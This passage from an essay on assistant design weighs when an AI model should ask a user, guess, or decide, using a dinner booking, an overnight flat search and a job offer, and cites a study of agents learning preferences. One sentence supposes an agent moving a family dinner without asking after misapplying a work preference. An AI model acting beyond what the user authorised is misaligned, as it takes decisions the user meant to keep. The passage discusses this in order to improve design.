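A user asks the assistant to book a dinner with a friend. One restaurant is quieter, and the other is £15 cheaper per person. Suppose the wrong choice would bother her as much as losing two minutes, and the assistant would guess wrong half the time. Asking would save her one minute on average, so the assistant shouldn't ask if the question would take her longer than that to read and answer. In that case, it books the quieter restaurant and tells her that the cheaper one also has a table. If it were going to book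 30 such dinners a year, it should ask her for a rule, because a single answer could save her half an hour.

But the assistant could misjudge the stakes. If the dinner were for her father's eightieth birthday, she might care a great deal which restaurant the assistant chose, even if her request looked just as casual. When the assistant can't tell how much a choice matters, it should ask the user about that before asking about the tradeoff.

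For the second case, suppose the user has taken the job, and at 11 pm she asks an agent to find her a flat. At 1 am it finds that flats near the station, which would make visits to her father easier, are far from the office. It has two hours of work left that doesn't depend on the area, such as comparing removal firms, and two hours of work specific to each area. She can answer questions when she wakes at 7 am.

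| What the agent does at 1 am | When it finishes what she needs |
| --- | --- |
| Stops until she answers | 11 am |
| Does the shared work, then waits | 9 am |
| Guesses which area she wants | 5 am if right, 9 am if wrong |
| Does the shared work and researches both areas | 7 am |

Researching both areas is best here. It takes two extra hours of computing, but the results are ready when she wakes. A correct guess would gain nothing, because the search would finish at 5 am, while she was still asleep. If the agent guessed and she woke to a polished shortlist of flats near the office, she might not realise there was a tradeoff to decide. The agent also shouldn't pay a deposit in either area before she decides.

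This approach becomes impractical with more decisions, since five separate two-way choices produce 32 combinations. The agent would do better to look for likely conflicts before it starts and ask about them together while she is still awake.

In the job offer case, none of the four questions has a "yes" answer, so the assistant leaves the decision to the user. It shows her Stay, Move and the split week, and warns her that the offer will lapse if she doesn't reply. If she then writes "You pick", the answer to the first question becomes "yes", and the assistant can recommend an option.

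### Recommendations the user can adjust

A mixed design gives the user a provisional recommendation and lets her change the weighting behind it. The assistant might say that it leans towards staying because it counted care slightly more than work, and show a slider for changing those weights. The user saves time if she agrees with the recommendation, and if she disagrees, she can see what would change it.

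A user who accepts the slider's starting position without understanding it hasn't really made the decision herself. She needs to see what the setting implies for her father and her career, and how small a change would reverse the advice.

Even a user who tries every setting of the slider has less control than she might think, because none of them recommends the split week. She may conclude that this compromise is a bad option for her, when the formula excludes it whatever she prefers. The assistant can reduce this problem by showing all three options beside the slider and also letting her set minimums.

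In another design, the assistant shows her the options first and gives its opinion only if she asks. This gives her a chance to think about the tradeoff before she sees a verdict. It also adds a step, so it suits the job offer better than the restaurant booking.

### Standing instructions

A standing instruction lets the user settle a tradeoff in advance, so she doesn't have to answer the same question repeatedly. For example, she might tell the assistant to keep her father's hospital appointments when they clash with meetings, unless she has marked the meeting as essential. The decision remains hers as long as the assistant applies the instruction only to the kind of case she had in mind.

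Current agents may not reliably learn when a user wants to be asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn how users wanted help, including when to ask for confirmation. The study simulated four users, modelled on television characters, over 99 sessions each. In 18 of 56 cases, a user wanted different treatment at work and in personal life. Agents that retrieved stored memories did no better at choosing the right behaviour than agents with no memory. Agents that kept notes in files were more accurate, but they also applied preferences in the wrong settings. An agent with this fault, if allowed to reschedule work meetings without asking, might also move a family dinner without asking.

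Specific instructions may work better than general priorities. In the study by Chen and colleagues, how much people said they valued qualities such as factuality or creativity did little to predict which concrete features they rewarded. But people who had asked for shorter replies gave length less weight when they rated later ones. This evidence concerns the style of replies, but the same may be true of life decisions, where "never cancel a hospital appointment without asking me" leaves the assistant much less to interpret than "family comes first".

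A user could also give the instruction "always just tell me what to do". This would save her the most time, and the assistant can follow it when she is choosing a film or a train. But she may have had only such choices in mind when she gave it, not a job offer that would take her away from her father. The assistant should check that she wants a verdict on the job offer before giving one.
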